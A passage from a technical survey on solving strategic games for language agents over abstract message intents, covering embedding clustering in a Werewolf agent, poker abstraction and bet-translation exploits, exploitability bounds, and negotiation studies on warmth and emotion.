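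The solver also seems to have helped. When GPT-3.5's judgments of which statements were better replaced the solved strategy, the first-iteration agent's win rates were only 0.38 ± 0.16 as Werewolves and 0.12 ± 0.07 as Villagers. In a four-player version of the game, the starting number of clusters made little difference after three iterations, with Werewolf win rates of 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for one, two and three clusters.

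Two further iterations of the main experiment raised the win rates only to 0.76 ± 0.10 and 0.30 ± 0.07. Xu and colleagues call this convergence, and argue that the process must in theory end because a limited vocabulary and message length allow only finitely many messages. With 20-word messages and a 10,000-word vocabulary, however, it could take up to 10⁸⁰ iterations to end. The plateau after five iterations shows that the agent has stopped improving against this opponent, but the clusters could still be missing strategies that the language model never generates.

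Xu and colleagues report exploitability only for Rock-Paper-Scissors-Spock-Lizard, where the complete list of moves to find has five entries. The third-iteration agent chose all five equally often and reached an exploitability of 0. For Werewolf, they report no exploitability, over intents or in free text, but they show two conversations in which a person tries to throw off the agent, which is playing a Werewolf. In one, a Villager offers to help the Werewolves win if they reveal themselves, and in the other, a Villager chats about the weather. The agent uses both remarks to cast suspicion on the speaker. These replies are sensible, but two selected examples are weak evidence of how the agent would handle an opponent who tries many messages and keeps the ones that work.

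### Opposite accusations, similar vectors

Clustering by embedding assumes that statements with nearby vectors are the same strategic move. Suppose a player in Werewolf might say any of these:

1. "I am the Seer, and player_2 is a Werewolf."
2. "I am the Seer, and player_2 is not a Werewolf."
3. "My check last night found one of the killers: player_2."

The first two statements differ by one word but call for opposite votes. The first and third make the same claim but share only the words "the" and "player_2". If overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the pair, the opposite statements score 9/10 and the matching ones score 2/17, or 0.12.

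Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested how embedding models handle such pairs. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. An instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients and an instruction to administer it to them had a similarity of 0.96. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance that k-means uses is

$$\lVert e(m) - e(m') \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(e(m), e(m')),$$

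or about 0.08 in this case, on a scale that runs up to 4. With only a few clusters, a boundary will seldom fall between two points that close.

People typically reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, but restate it by choosing new words. In Frias's texts, the average overlap was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for faithful restatements. Across nine embedding set-ups and 20 original sentences, the reversal moved the vector less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons. Clustering these sentences by distance would therefore tend to group opposites and separate sentences that agree.

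But embeddings can still distinguish some reversals from paraphrases. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that had equally high word overlap with the original, the two strongest set-ups gave the paraphrase the higher similarity about 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results come from one author's small sets of sentences, with ten pairs per condition. The tests used only models that run locally, so they did not cover the OpenAI model used in the Werewolf experiments.

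Other researchers have found the same weakness to varying degrees. In a simple example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose models did not rate a sentence as much closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. *Sentence Smith* (2025) reports that embedding models failed in 29% of cases involving negation and 21% of cases that swapped who did what to whom, though many models did moderately well. Swapped roles matter in Werewolf, where a player who says "player_2 is protecting player_4" is accusing a different person of lying than one who says "player_4 is protecting player_2". Further training can help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses sentences written by a language model to make embeddings more sensitive to negation and hedging.

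Statements in Werewolf are also easier to tell apart than Frias's minimal edits. The statements often run to several sentences, and a Seer who accuses someone usually then demands a vote. This may be why direct accusations eventually got their own cluster. Xu and colleagues plot the clusters and describe their contents, but don't measure how often two statements in a cluster call for the same vote.

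Even with a perfect embedding, there would be too few clusters to capture the details that matter. On the first day, if nobody has been eliminated, a Seer could make 12 different reports, saying that any of the six other players is or isn't a Werewolf. The third-iteration Seer has only four clusters for everything it might say. An accusation against a Werewolf and one against a Villager can therefore count as the same move in the abstract game, although the first helps the village and the second may cause it to lose. The Cicero-like agent's hand-written list is cruder about tactics but specifies the target.

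### Grouping messages by their effect

Yarats and Lewis avoided part of this problem by fitting codes to the reply. The idea has a more exact form. Let $\rho(a \mid h, m)$ be the probability that a particular listener takes action $a$ after conversation $h$ and message $m$. Two messages are close in effect if

$$\delta(m, m') = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \left| \rho(a \mid h, m) - \rho(a \mid h, m') \right|$$

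is small. Suppose a listener votes against player_2 with probability 0.70 after the first of the three statements above, 0.05 after the second and 0.68 after the third, and otherwise abstains. Then $\delta$ is 0.65 for the near-identical pair and 0.02 for the pair with almost no words in common. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the message matters only through this one vote, replacing one message with another changes the average payoff by at most $\delta$. Cosine similarity provides no such limit.

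The drawback is that $\delta$ describes one listener. In the coin game, grouping by effect correctly gives a long apology its own intent for the Guesser that leans towards "left" after hearing one, but for a Guesser who ignores apologies, it would belong with silence. Yarats and Lewis's codes reflect how the people in their transcripts responded, and someone who bargains differently might respond very differently to two messages that share a code. This could be one reason the advantage over the word-by-word model was so much smaller against people.

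Grouping messages by their effect on the listener is harder when solving a game, because the listener's strategy changes as the solver runs. If accusations become common, listeners may stop believing them, and messages that used to have different effects may then have the same one. The intents would then need recomputing, which changes the game being solved. Clusters based on an embedding stay fixed while the solver runs, and they require only the messages. Grouping by effect also requires data on replies, and most messages in a transcript occur once and get one reply. Yarats and Lewis's program therefore has to generalise from similar texts, which makes the grouping depend partly on wording again.

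### Learned codes after the Werewolf agent

Work from 2026 uses learned codes mainly to control or speed up a model's own output. In *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026), one network reads the text up to and including the next step and infers a code for that step. A second network learns to choose codes without seeing that step, and reinforcement learning then improves its choices. The codes explain the next piece of text, so they are closer to Zhao and colleagues' codes than to Yarats and Lewis's. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) groups sequences of small steps into larger units so that an agent makes fewer decisions. Neither paper defines its codes or units by their effect on an opponent.

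Research on social deduction games has also continued to use defined lists of actions. The agents in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) play Werewolf and the related game Avalon, and a parser turns each reply into a structured action such as a vote, a team proposal or an accusation. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reject separating the choice of a move from its wording. They have varied models play Werewolf together, mark responses as desirable or unacceptable, and train the model on whole responses. This training can reward one wording of a strategy over another, which isn't possible with Xu and colleagues' clusters, but it doesn't produce a list of moves for a solver to analyse.

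## Does low exploitability over intents carry over to free text?

Suppose a solver finds a strategy that no opponent in the abstract game can beat by more than a small amount. It is tempting to conclude that an opponent who writes freely can't beat it by much either. Four premises would justify this conclusion:

1. Every message that is profitable against the agent falls under a listed intent.
2. Messages with the same intent have the same effect.
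3. The parser and the generator are faithful, so the parser finds the intent a message really has and the generator's messages have the intent that the player chose.
4. Payoffs in the abstract game match those in the real game.

Given these premises, an opponent can take any free-text plan for beating the agent and replace each message with one that the generator writes for the same intent. The agent reacts the same way and the opponent earns the same amount, so choosing intents is as good for the opponent as writing freely.

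The systems described so far give reasons to doubt all four. The number of messages influenced Cicero's imitation agents, and wording alone could change Cicero's predictions. The rules from He and colleagues could misclassify a complaint as an offer, and Gemp and colleagues' scoring model assigned value to deals that never happened.

### A lower bound, at best

Part of the argument survives without the premises. Let $b_Z(\sigma)$ be the most that an opponent can win on average from agent $\sigma$ by choosing intents and sending whatever the generator writes. Let $b_M(\sigma)$ be the most that it can win by sending any messages it likes. Then

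$$b_Z(\sigma) \leq b_M(\sigma),$$

because the free-text opponent can always imitate the other one. It can run the same generator on the same intents and send the results. If the plan depends on the parser's labels for the agent's replies, it can run the parser too. Free text adds options and removes none, so a measurement over intents can miss ways of beating the agent but can't invent them.

This comparison requires a common baseline. Exploitability subtracts the value of the game from the opponent's winnings, and the abstract game may have a different value from the free-text game. Suppose an opponent can win 0.3 from the agent with intents and 0.4 with free text, and the value of the game to the opponent is 0 in the abstract game and 0.2 in the free-text game. The exploitabilities are then 0.3 and 0.2, so the agent appears less exploitable in free text even though the opponent can win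 more there. Subtracting the same number from both winnings avoids the problem. In the coin game, both values are 0, so the baseline is already the same. NashConv also avoids the problem, because it subtracts what the players earn with their current strategies, and that amount is the same in both games if the payoffs are real.

The opponent also has to play against the real agent. If the solver uses a model of the agent instead, the result may not even be a lower bound on exploitability. If the modelled Guesser believes every message, its exploitability is 1, but the real Guesser might ignore messages and guess evenly, which makes its exploitability 0. A model that is too sceptical would underestimate exploitability. Inaccurate payoffs, like those from Gemp and colleagues' scoring model, can also make the estimate too high or too low.

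### Two ways to say "left"

The gap between the two measures can be large even in a very small game. Suppose the generator in the coin game has two wordings for the intent "left", "It's on the left" and "Left side, I promise", and uses each half the time. The Guesser guesses left 90% of the time after the first wording and 10% of the time after the second. After "right" or silence, it guesses each side half the time.

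A Hider who chooses the intent "left" can't control the wording. The Guesser therefore guesses left with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5,$$

and the Hider wins 0 on average wherever it puts the coin. The other two intents also earn 0, so exploitability over intents is 0, the best possible score. But a Hider who writes its own messages can always send "It's on the left" and put the coin on the right. The Guesser is then wrong 90% of the time, and the Hider wins 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per round. It can win the same amount by always promising "Left side" and putting the coin on the left.

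The only premise that fails here is that messages with the same intent have the same effect. The list covers both messages, the payoffs are exact, and the parser recovers the intent every time, so $r = 1$. Sampling more messages from the generator wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would only bring the average closer to 0.

Exploitability over intents also depends on how often the generator uses each wording. If it used the first wording 60% of the time, the Guesser would guess left with probability 0.58 after this intent, and exploitability over intents would be 0.16, while free-text exploitability would still be 0.8. Weaknesses to rare wordings are even easier to miss. If the Guesser always guesses left after a wording that the generator uses 1% of the time, and guesses evenly after everything else, exploitability over intents is 0.01 and free-text exploitability is 1.

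Listing the two wordings as separate intents would expose the weakness. As with the added tones, a longer list can't lower a fixed agent's measured exploitability. But researchers usually also solve the game again with the longer list, and the resulting agent may be easier to beat than the old one. The evidence comes from poker, where researchers made the same inference with bets instead of messages and could sometimes check the result.

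### Finer abstractions, weaker poker players

In no-limit poker, players choose how much to bet, so a player with 20,000 chips has about 20,000 possible bet sizes (*Search in Imperfect Information Games*, 2021). Researchers therefore made the game smaller by allowing only a few sizes, such as the pot (the chips already at stake) or all-in (every chip the player has left), and by grouping similar cards, as Zinkevich and colleagues did in limit poker. They then used the smaller game's solution against opponents who could bet any amount.

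They generally assumed that a larger abstract game would give a stronger player. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested this assumption in Leduc poker, the six-card game mentioned earlier, which is small enough to compute an exact best response in the full game. Their no-limit version allowed 12 bet sizes. They solved versions with shorter lists and measured how much the first player's strategy could lose in the full game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand:

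| Bets on both players' lists | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 |
| Pot, double pot, all-in | 255.4 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 |
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | 94.0 |

Each strategy comes from an equilibrium of its own abstract game, so its exploitability there is 0 apart from small numerical errors. The longest list gave the least exploitable strategy, but adding pot-sized bets to the shortest list made the strategy much more exploitable. Grouping cards had similar effects. In limit Leduc poker, where the rules fix the bet sizes, a strategy that treated jacks and queens alike had an exploitability of 272.2, compared with 359.9 for one that distinguished all three ranks.

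Waugh and colleagues explain the problem with a small zero-sum game. The row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses a, b, c or d, and the table shows what the row player wins:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the row player chooses B. In the full game, the best choice is $p = 8/9$, which guarantees an average payoff of 5.33. If the column player's list contains only a and b, any $p$ of at least 5/8 guarantees 7 in this abstract game. In the full game, those same strategies guarantee only between 3.75 and 5.33, depending on $p$. They include the true equilibrium strategy, $p = 8/9$.

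Adding c to the column player's list leaves only one equilibrium, at $p = 6/11$. The row player appears to be guaranteed 6.36 but gets only 6 × 6/11 = 3.27 if the column player chooses d, which is less than the worst result for any equilibrium of the game without c. The row player uses A more often to defend against c, but A does badly against d, which is still missing from the list.

Adding intents to the agent's list can also make its strategy worse in the full game. If the abstract game allows the row player only B and the column player only c, the row player gets 5, which is also the least B can earn in the full game. If the abstract game also allows A, the row player switches to it and gets 8, but in the full game A can earn 0. The extra move lets the row player take advantage of an opponent who can't punish it. Similarly, a negotiating agent could learn to bluff if the opponent's list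 has no intent for calling the bluff.

Waugh and colleagues also proved that giving the agent more strategies can't make it more exploitable if the opponent has every move in the full game. This is because the solver then picks the agent's strategy with the best true worst case. In no-limit Leduc poker, restricting the opponent left the agent far more exploitable than restricting the agent did. An agent limited to all-in bets had an exploitability of only 5.7 when its opponent in the solved game had all 12 bets. When the agent had all 12 bets and the opponent had four, the figure was 103.2. This is a problem for games over intents, because a solver can't list every message the opponent could send.

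Strategies with an exploitability of 0 in the abstract game can also differ in how exploitable they are in the full game. In limit Leduc poker, Waugh and colleagues solved an abstract game that grouped only the opponent's cards, and got a strategy with an exploitability of 345.7 in the full game. Another equilibrium of the same abstract game had an exploitability of 232.9. Finding the least exploitable equilibrium required fully representing the opponent's strategies, which the abstraction was meant to avoid.

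### Bets outside the list

When an opponent makes a bet that isn't on a poker program's list, the program has to translate it into one that is. The usual method in 2009, hard translation, always picked the closest listed bet. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, showed how an opponent can exploit this method.

Closeness here depends on the ratio between two bets. If a pot-sized bet is 16 dollars and an all-in bet is 900 dollars, the border between them is

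$$\sqrt{16 \times 900} = 120.$$

The program therefore responds to a bet of 119 dollars as if it were 16, but the pot contains the larger amount. An opponent can bet near the top of the range with good cards and near the bottom with bad ones, and the program treats both bets as the same.

Schnizlein and colleagues built an opponent that exploits the borders without looking at its own cards. After the first three public cards appear, it makes the largest bet that the program will still interpret as pot-sized. The program now believes the pot is much smaller than it is. After the next public card, the opponent makes the smallest bet that counts as all-in. The program folds too often, because it thinks there is little to win. These are the opponents' average winnings in dollars per hand, in a game with a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) of 2 dollars:

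| Opponent | Against hard translation | Against soft translation |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits the borders and ignores its cards | 27.01 | −5.66 |
| Bets more with good hands and less with bad ones | 5.42 | 1.50 |
| Plays a solved strategy that bets 75% of the pot | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Plays a solved strategy that bets 125% of the pot | −0.01 | −0.02 |

For comparison, the winner of the previous year's no-limit competition, which used hard translation, beat the runner-up by 0.22 dollars per hand. The solved strategies in the last two rows also made unlisted bets, but they didn't choose them to exploit the translation, and they gained almost nothing. A language agent could similarly lose little to unusual messages from ordinary users and still lose heavily to someone who picks messages deliberately. Schnizlein and colleagues also report a method for finding the borders, which estimates a program's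 hard translation accurately within 100 hands.

Their repair, soft translation, picks at random between the two nearest listed bets, with the closer one more likely. A bet of 120 dollars is equally likely to count as 16 or 900, while a bet of 40 dollars counts as 16 about 93% of the time. In a no-limit version of Leduc poker, where they could compute exact best responses, soft translation reduced exploitability in all 16 comparisons, which tested eight lists of bets in both seats. With the most complete list, exploitability fell from 0.41 to 0.23 dollars per hand in one seat but only from 0.50 to 0.41 in the other.

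Ganzfried and Sandholm (2013), in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, found that earlier methods were still highly exploitable and proposed the pseudo-harmonic mapping. Let $x$ be the opponent's bet as a fraction of the pot, and let $A$ and $B$ be the nearest listed bets below and above it. The program interprets the bet as $A$ with probability

$$f(x) = \frac{(B - x)(1 + A)}{(B - A)(1 + x)}.$$

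The formula comes from exact solutions of simplified poker games, so it accounts for a bet's effect on the opponent's incentives as well as the bet's size. With a pot of 16 dollars, the 40-dollar bet has $x = 2.5$, $A = 1$ and $B = 56.25$. The probability of interpreting it as pot-sized is 56%, compared with 93% under soft translation. The new mapping was much less exploitable than the earlier ones and performed only slightly worse against ordinary poker programs. Ganzfried and Sandholm also found that a program can sometimes do better if its list includes suboptimal bets and leaves out optimal ones, so the list can't be built reliably by choosing the moves that look best.

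*My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes errors that this mapping still caused when the program Claudico used it against four leading human players. In one hand, a player made a raise slightly below the smallest on Claudico's list. Claudico mapped the raise to a call, which adds no extra chips, although the probability of doing so was only about 3%. Its count of the chips it had committed was then far too low, and it later folded a strong hand after putting in about three quarters of its stack. In another hand, it counted about 7,000 chips invested when the true figure was close to 10,000.

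Ganzfried argues that a better mapping or a different choice of listed bets wouldn't have removed the problem, since any list short enough to make the game solvable has gaps. An early misreading can also distort later decisions, because the program keeps playing from the wrong position. A parser that mistakes a complaint about a price for an offer could likewise leave a negotiating agent with the wrong offer on record for the rest of the conversation.

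### From 90 to at least 2,403

At first, worst-case loss could be measured exactly only in toy games. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Bowling and colleagues, 2011) extended exact measurement to full-size limit Texas Hold'em, but the no-limit game remained too large. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) therefore used a simpler opponent, called local best response, to find a lower bound on a program's worst-case loss.

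This opponent knows the program's strategy but not its cards. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's moves, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. If the program would raise 80% of the time with one pair and 20% of the time with another, a raise multiplies the odds of the first pair against the second by four. The opponent then picks the move with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody bets again after the program responds.

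This assumption makes it a fairly crude player, but all its moves are legal, so it can't win more than a true best response. Its winnings therefore give a lower bound on exploitability, for the same reason that $b_Z(\sigma)$ can't exceed $b_M(\sigma)$. Lisý and Bowling let it choose between folding, calling, going all-in and 55 other bet sizes, from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot. It did best when it only checked or called in the first two betting rounds and chose among these options in the last two.

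All four competition programs tested against local best response lost more than three big blinds per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 0.75, so each program lost more than four times as much as it would have by always folding. Two of them had finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where matches between the top three were decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. The program that lost least to local best response was not the better of these two in direct play. Close results against similar programs did not show how much either program could lose.

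Games against experts didn't reveal such losses either. Lisý and Bowling didn't test Claudico, but it was the same general kind of program as those they did. It lost to its human opponents by about 0.09 big blinds per hand over 80,000 hands. The humans were excellent players, but they had to work out its weaknesses while playing, without access to its strategy.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished all its cards but listed only pot-sized and all-in bets, along with folding and calling. This is the closest match to an agent solved over intents, because the unlisted moves are the main thing its abstract game leaves out. The results, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, were:

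| Opponent | Opponent's winnings |
|---|---|
| True best response using only listed bets | 90 |
| Local best response using only listed bets | −536 |
| Local best response using 56 bets, against hard translation | 2,403 |
| Local best response using 56 bets, against soft translation | 1,981 |

Unlisted bets raised the program's known exploitability from 90 to at least 2,403, a factor of about 27. Even with only folding, calling and five well-spread bets, the opponent won 1,849 against hard translation. The negative number came from a weak opponent, whose loss is not evidence that an agent is safe, since the true best response with the same bets won 90.

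The competition programs' main weakness, however, was the way they grouped cards, not unlisted bets. Two of them, both versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, lost more than 4.7 big blinds per hand to an opponent that used only bets on their own lists. They lost because they treated different hands alike, and the opponent, which knew its own cards exactly, profited from the resulting mistakes. This suggests that a language agent with a complete list of opponent moves could still be exploited if its own strategy ignores important differences between situations. Xu and colleagues' Werewolf clusters have this weakness because there are too few of them to record whom a player accuses.

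*Search in Imperfect Information Games* calls soft translation "in many ways just a Band-Aid on a bullet wound" and considers abstraction-based poker methods mostly obsolete. Abstraction was still useful in Libratus, the program that beat four top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em, but Libratus no longer relied on an abstract solution alone. It also re-solved the current part of the game in more detail during play. Researchers stopped treating a good score in the abstract game as evidence of safety in the full one.

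### What an error bound requires

The poker results show that the inference can fail badly, but it can be proved under suitable conditions. Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, match each information set in the original game with one in the abstract game. They then measure how play from the two can differ in payoffs, in the probabilities of chance events, and in how likely the players' strategies are to lead to each outcome. If neither player can gain more than ε′ by changing strategy in the abstract game, then in the original game neither can gain more than ε′ plus terms for these differences.

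This holds for any number of players and for games that aren't zero-sum, and it accounts for the whole loss from abstraction. But the calculation uses a best response in the original game, so it can explain the error afterwards but can't certify an agent in advance. Kroer and Sandholm need a further condition to get a guarantee that doesn't depend on the best response. Roughly, when two situations are grouped together, the players' own choices must make matching outcomes equally likely in both. The best practical poker abstractions don't satisfy the stricter version of this condition that earlier proofs used.

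Similar payoffs aren't enough without it. Kroer and Sandholm construct a zero-sum game in which the abstract payoffs are exactly right and a player still loses 1/2 by using the abstract equilibrium. The same problem arises in the coin game if the agent is a Hider who places the coin left or right with equal probability and always tells the truth, and the parser gives "left" and "right" the same intent, "announce". A Guesser who sees only this intent can't do better than chance, so the Hider's exploitability over intents is 0. A Guesser who reads the message wins every round, so the Hider's free-text exploitability is 1. The payoffs for every coin and guess are the same in both games, which differ only in what the Guesser knows before guessing.

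An opponent can benefit from reading free text as well as from writing it. If the generator's wording depends on an agent's private information, the opponent may learn something from the wording that isn't in the intents.

For opponents who write freely, a simple bound shows what researchers would have to measure. Suppose the agent answers each of $n$ messages with a move from a fixed list, and payoffs depend on moves, private information and intents but not on wording. Let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. Recall that $\delta$ measures how differently a listener responds to two messages, and let $\Delta$ be its largest value between any two conversations with the same intents and the same replies so far. If the list is complete and the parser and generator are faithful, then

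$$b_M(\sigma) \leq b_Z(\sigma) + n \Delta R.$$

To see why, we can replace each of the opponent's messages with a generated message that has the same intent. Each time the agent replies, it makes the same move in both cases with probability at least $1 - \Delta$, if we match the random choices in the two cases as closely as possible. All $n$ replies are therefore the same with probability at least $1 - n\Delta$. When they aren't, the opponent's payoff changes by at most $R$.

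If $\Delta$ is 0, this is the original inference. If it is 0.02, an opponent who sends ten messages in a game with payoffs from −1 to 1 could gain up to 10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.4 more than the score over intents indicates. In the coin example with two wordings, $\Delta$ is 0.8 and the bound allows an extra 1.6, which is useless because nobody can win more than 1. The bound is conservative, but the greater difficulty is measuring $\Delta$, because it is a maximum over all conversations. Testing some of them can show that $\Delta$ is large but can't prove that it is small.

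### Measuring exploitability in the unreduced game

When the original game is small enough, researchers can compute exploitability directly instead of bounding it. *Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) does this for abstractions that a language model helps to build. The system groups private hands, not bets or messages. It gives the model a description of the game and asks for strategic features, such as how likely a hand is to be overtaken by a later card. The model scores every hand from 0 to 1 on each feature. The system removes features that barely vary or nearly duplicate others, then clusters the hands with k-means.

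A solver then finds a strategy for the abstract game, where all hands in a cluster must be played the same way. Li and Huang calculate how much an exact best response in the unabstracted game would win against this strategy. The opponent doesn't have to group its hands, so this amount includes the strategy's losses from errors in the clusters.

They tested the method on two publicly available poker endgames, each with four public cards showing and one to come. The standard method, used for comparison, groups hands by expected strength, meaning the chance of winning against a random hand. With 20 clusters, the language model's features gave a strategy that was on average 28% more exploitable than the standard one. With 50 clusters it was 22% less exploitable, and with 100 clusters it was 62% less. These results came from GPT-5.5 and depended on a strong model, since two smaller open-weight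 models did worse than the standard method at both 50 and 100 clusters.

One of Li and Huang's comparisons is relevant to learned intents. They had a language model describe each hand in words and clustered the embeddings of these descriptions, much as Xu and colleagues clustered statements in Werewolf. With 50 clusters, the resulting strategies were 2.2 and 3.8 times as exploitable in the two endgames as those based on scored features, though much less exploitable than those based on random grouping. Asking a model about specific strategic features evidently preserved more of the information that mattered for strategy than comparing the text of its descriptions.

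The same method could suggest better intents by scoring messages on features such as how firmly they commit the speaker. But free text would have no equivalent of the final test. Li and Huang could compute exact best responses because the endgames have finite trees that a computer can search completely. A free-text game has no such tree, and they didn't test what happens when an opponent makes a move outside the list.

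### Distances between bets and between wordings

Free text poses less of a problem than unlisted poker bets in one respect, because cheap talk has no direct effect on payoffs. Poker programs lost to unlisted bets because the actual bet changed the pot, but the program responded to its translation of that bet. If an agent responds only to the parser's labels, an opponent gains nothing by choosing between two messages with the same label. Writing freely therefore gives the opponent no advantage, as long as the abstract game includes every label the parser can produce, including "unknown".

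The manager in He et al. works roughly this way, since it chooses its next act without seeing the words. An agent protected like this can't use any information that the labels omit, and the protection disappears if a message is itself a binding offer. It also doesn't cover agents such as Cicero or the negotiators in Gemp et al., whose language models read the full text of each message.

For those agents, the problem may be harder than in poker. Schnizlein and colleagues point out that bets lie on a number line. The repairs depend on this. A 40-dollar bet is between bets of 16 and 900 dollars, so a program can mix its responses to those two bets. Ganzfried notes that small changes in the listed bets cause only small changes in the pseudo-harmonic mapping. Lisý and Bowling could cover the whole range of bets with 56 sizes, since neighbouring sizes usually have similar effects.

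Messages have no agreed scale on which to place "It's on the left" and "Left side, I promise", and no obvious wording halfway between a threat and an apology. Researchers can compute distances between embeddings, but Frias found that these distances can put a sentence closer to its opposite than to its paraphrase. More flexible methods still need a description of what makes two moves similar. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (2014) avoids fixed groups by estimating regret from features of each situation and move, so what the program learns about one move affects its estimates for similar moves without treating them as identical. The features for bets can include the size of the bet and the pot, but somebody would first have to decide which features matter for messages.

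The distance $\delta$ captures what matters, but researchers can't use it to predict the agent's response to a new message because they need to know that response to calculate $\delta$.

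## Same intent, different words

Researchers therefore have to test whether wording matters when the intent stays the same. They could stop a negotiation at one point, keep the offer fixed and change only the sentence around it. For example, the television seller could ask for $245 warmly, curtly or in Hindi, and the researchers would count how often the same buyer accepts each version. If the acceptance rates differ, messages with the same intent aren't interchangeable for that buyer.

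Five recent studies come close to this test, but none holds the offers fixed. In each, the researchers change a prompt, a language or a channel and then let the agents negotiate freely. If a warm seller closes more deals, it may have asked for the same 245 dollars in a more pleasant way, or it may have asked for only 230. A list of intents that includes prices would capture the lower price but not the more pleasant wording. An instruction about manner can also change the speaker's moves, such as when it walks away, as well as its wording.

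### Warm prompts close more deals

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent negotiated with every other agent, producing about 120,000 negotiations across three scenarios. In one, a buyer and a seller haggled over a chair. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate, and both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and received the same standard instructions for each scenario, so only the entrants' prompts varied.

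Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness, sympathy and understanding of the other side's needs. Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often in every kind of scenario and earned more points in those with several issues. But when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents claimed more. The *p*-values for warmth were all below 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but even small effects can be significant in such a large sample.

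These results are compatible if warmth mainly prevents breakdowns. For example, if a warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations at 50 points each and a cold agent closes 60% at 60 points each, the warm agent averages 40 points per negotiation and the cold one 36, even though the cold agent earns more per deal. Comparing only completed deals may also be misleading, because warm agents may reach agreement in difficult negotiations that a cold agent would have abandoned, and those deals may be worth less to anyone.

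The entrants decided how warm to make their prompts, so warmth may have come with other differences. Someone who tells an agent to be sympathetic may also tell it to ask about the other side's priorities or to concede earlier. The agents also chose their own offers, and a warm prompt could have affected these as much as the wording. The study shows that warm agents did better overall, but it doesn't show whether warm wording helps when the offer is the same.

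A later version had appeared in *PNAS* by June 2026 (MIT Sloan, 2026). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that the expanded competition had 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations, and that linguistic warmth still drove the outcomes.

### Angry buyers walk away

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) set the manner themselves. They told a buyer and a seller to be angry, fearful, sad, surprised or happy, or gave no emotion, and tried all 36 combinations. The agents bargained over 350 real products. The retail price, the wholesale cost and the buyer's budget stayed the same whatever the emotions, but the prices that the agents proposed could vary. Five models took part, each playing both sides: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The buyer's emotion made a very large difference:

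| Buyer's emotion | Ended in a deal | Ended in rejection | Average discount in deals | Length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.39% | 87.19% | 0.0% | 6.08 |
| Fear | 3.52% | 54.91% | 17.4% | 13.86 |
| Sadness | 6.35% | 59.12% | 10.0% | 11.83 |
| Surprise | 13.09% | 55.73% | 8.0% | 12.66 |
| None | 15.33% | 56.94% | 8.6% | 10.61 |
| Happiness | 28.91% | 30.27% | 10.1% | 13.57 |

The remaining negotiations ran out of turns. All the deal rates look low partly because, in half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was only 80% of the wholesale cost, so no price could satisfy both sides. If nearly all the deals came from the other half, happy buyers reached a deal in about 58% of the negotiations where one was possible, and angry buyers still did so in less than 1%.

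But this gap reflects a change in the buyer's own strategy, not how sellers respond to an angry tone. The emotion was in the buyer's prompt, and in this set-up the buyer decides whether to accept, reject or continue. An abstract game with the moves "accept" and "reject" would also record an angry buyer rejecting nearly everything.

The prompts also included bargaining advice, such as telling angry agents to respond firmly and resist aggressive discount requests. To check whether this advice caused the effect, Luca and colleagues ran a version with the emotion alone. Averaged over the sellers' emotions, angry buyers made deals in 0.4% of negotiations and happy buyers in 28.9%, almost exactly as before. A single word about mood therefore changed what the buyer did. This matters for the tones that Gemp and colleagues gave their solver as moves, since an instruction to sound angry may change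 what an agent accepts as well as how it writes.

Varying the seller's emotion is closer to a test of wording, because the buyer sees only the seller's messages. Deal rates ranged from 5.95% with angry sellers to 17.98% with surprised ones, compared with about 12% for sellers with no emotion. But in completed deals, surprised sellers gave an average discount of 17.5% and angry sellers 7.8%, so buyers may have been responding to better offers.

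Sellers also seemed to concede faster to angry buyers, lowering the price by 12.7% of the retail price per round, compared with 4.5% for happy buyers. Much of this difference arises because the measure divides the total price drop by the number of rounds, and angry buyers left early. Multiplying each group's average rate by its average number of rounds suggests, very roughly, that the total drop was only about a quarter larger with angry buyers.

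### The same games in four languages

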